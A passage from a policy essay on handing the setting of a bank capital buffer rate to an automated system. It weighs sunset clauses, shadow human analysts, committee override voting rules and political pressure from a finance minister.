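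The law should also expire. The Czech rate applies until the central bank replaces it, and an open-ended term is sensible for a rate but would be risky for the power to set one. The system's mandate could lapse after three years unless the legislature renewed it. If it lapsed, the committee would set the rate again. This would apply Tucker's view that an assembly's key role is to decide whether to maintain, amend or repeal a regime. It would also make lock-in less likely, because those who wanted to keep the arrangement, rather than those who wanted to end it, would have to find the votes.

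The system would make only 12 decisions in three years, so legislators would also need to see how it handled simulated crises and how its rates compared with the rates people would have set. An expiry date gives banks an occasion to lobby, and it might fall in the middle of a crisis. Letting legislators extend the term once, for six months and by open vote, would deal with the crisis problem but not the lobbying.

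The comparison requires staff who can still set the rate themselves. Five analysts could propose their own rate every quarter before seeing the system's, and once a year the committee could decide without the system. At €120,000 each, the analysts would cost €600,000 a year, which is very little next to a buffer of €1.25 billion. They would also guard against the loss of human skill, the form of lock-in that takes longest to repair. Without them, the chair would find it hard to use the power to suspend the system, because nobody would know what rate to set instead.

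### Political pressure through the override

A critic could object that an override brings back the pressure that delegation was meant to remove. Suppose the system sets 2% a year before an election and the finance minister prefers 1%. The lower figure would require €1 billion less capital, which could support another €10 billion of lending if banks must hold total capital worth 10% of their risk-weighted assets. The minister therefore has a strong reason to lobby the committee. As in the inflation model, one weak restriction on the people who can change the decision is enough to weaken the promise.

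This objection is serious if the minister holds the override. Tucker would allow elected politicians an override only if the law explicitly provides for it and they disclose its use to the legislature and the public. The objection is weaker if a committee whose members serve long, staggered terms holds the override. A minister could still press the committee in private, but the committee would have to publish a reason for the lower rate and defend it if a crisis followed.

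The voting rule can also help protect the decision from ministers. Pressure before an election is usually for easier credit, so the rule could require four of the six votes to go above the system's rate and five to go below it. The Basel rules on foreign lending have a similar bias, since they let a home authority add to another country's buffer but not subtract from it. Five votes should not be hard to find in a crisis, when the case for releasing capital is much clearer than in a boom. Still, two stubborn or frightened members could delay a release that the economy badly needed.

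Setting the rate would still be political without the override, because somebody would have to choose the supplier, approve updates and decide which past crises the model should learn from. A minister who could not get the rate changed could push for a model that tends to set lower rates. That choice might affect every rate for years, and it would attract much less attention than a committee overruling its system and having to explain why.
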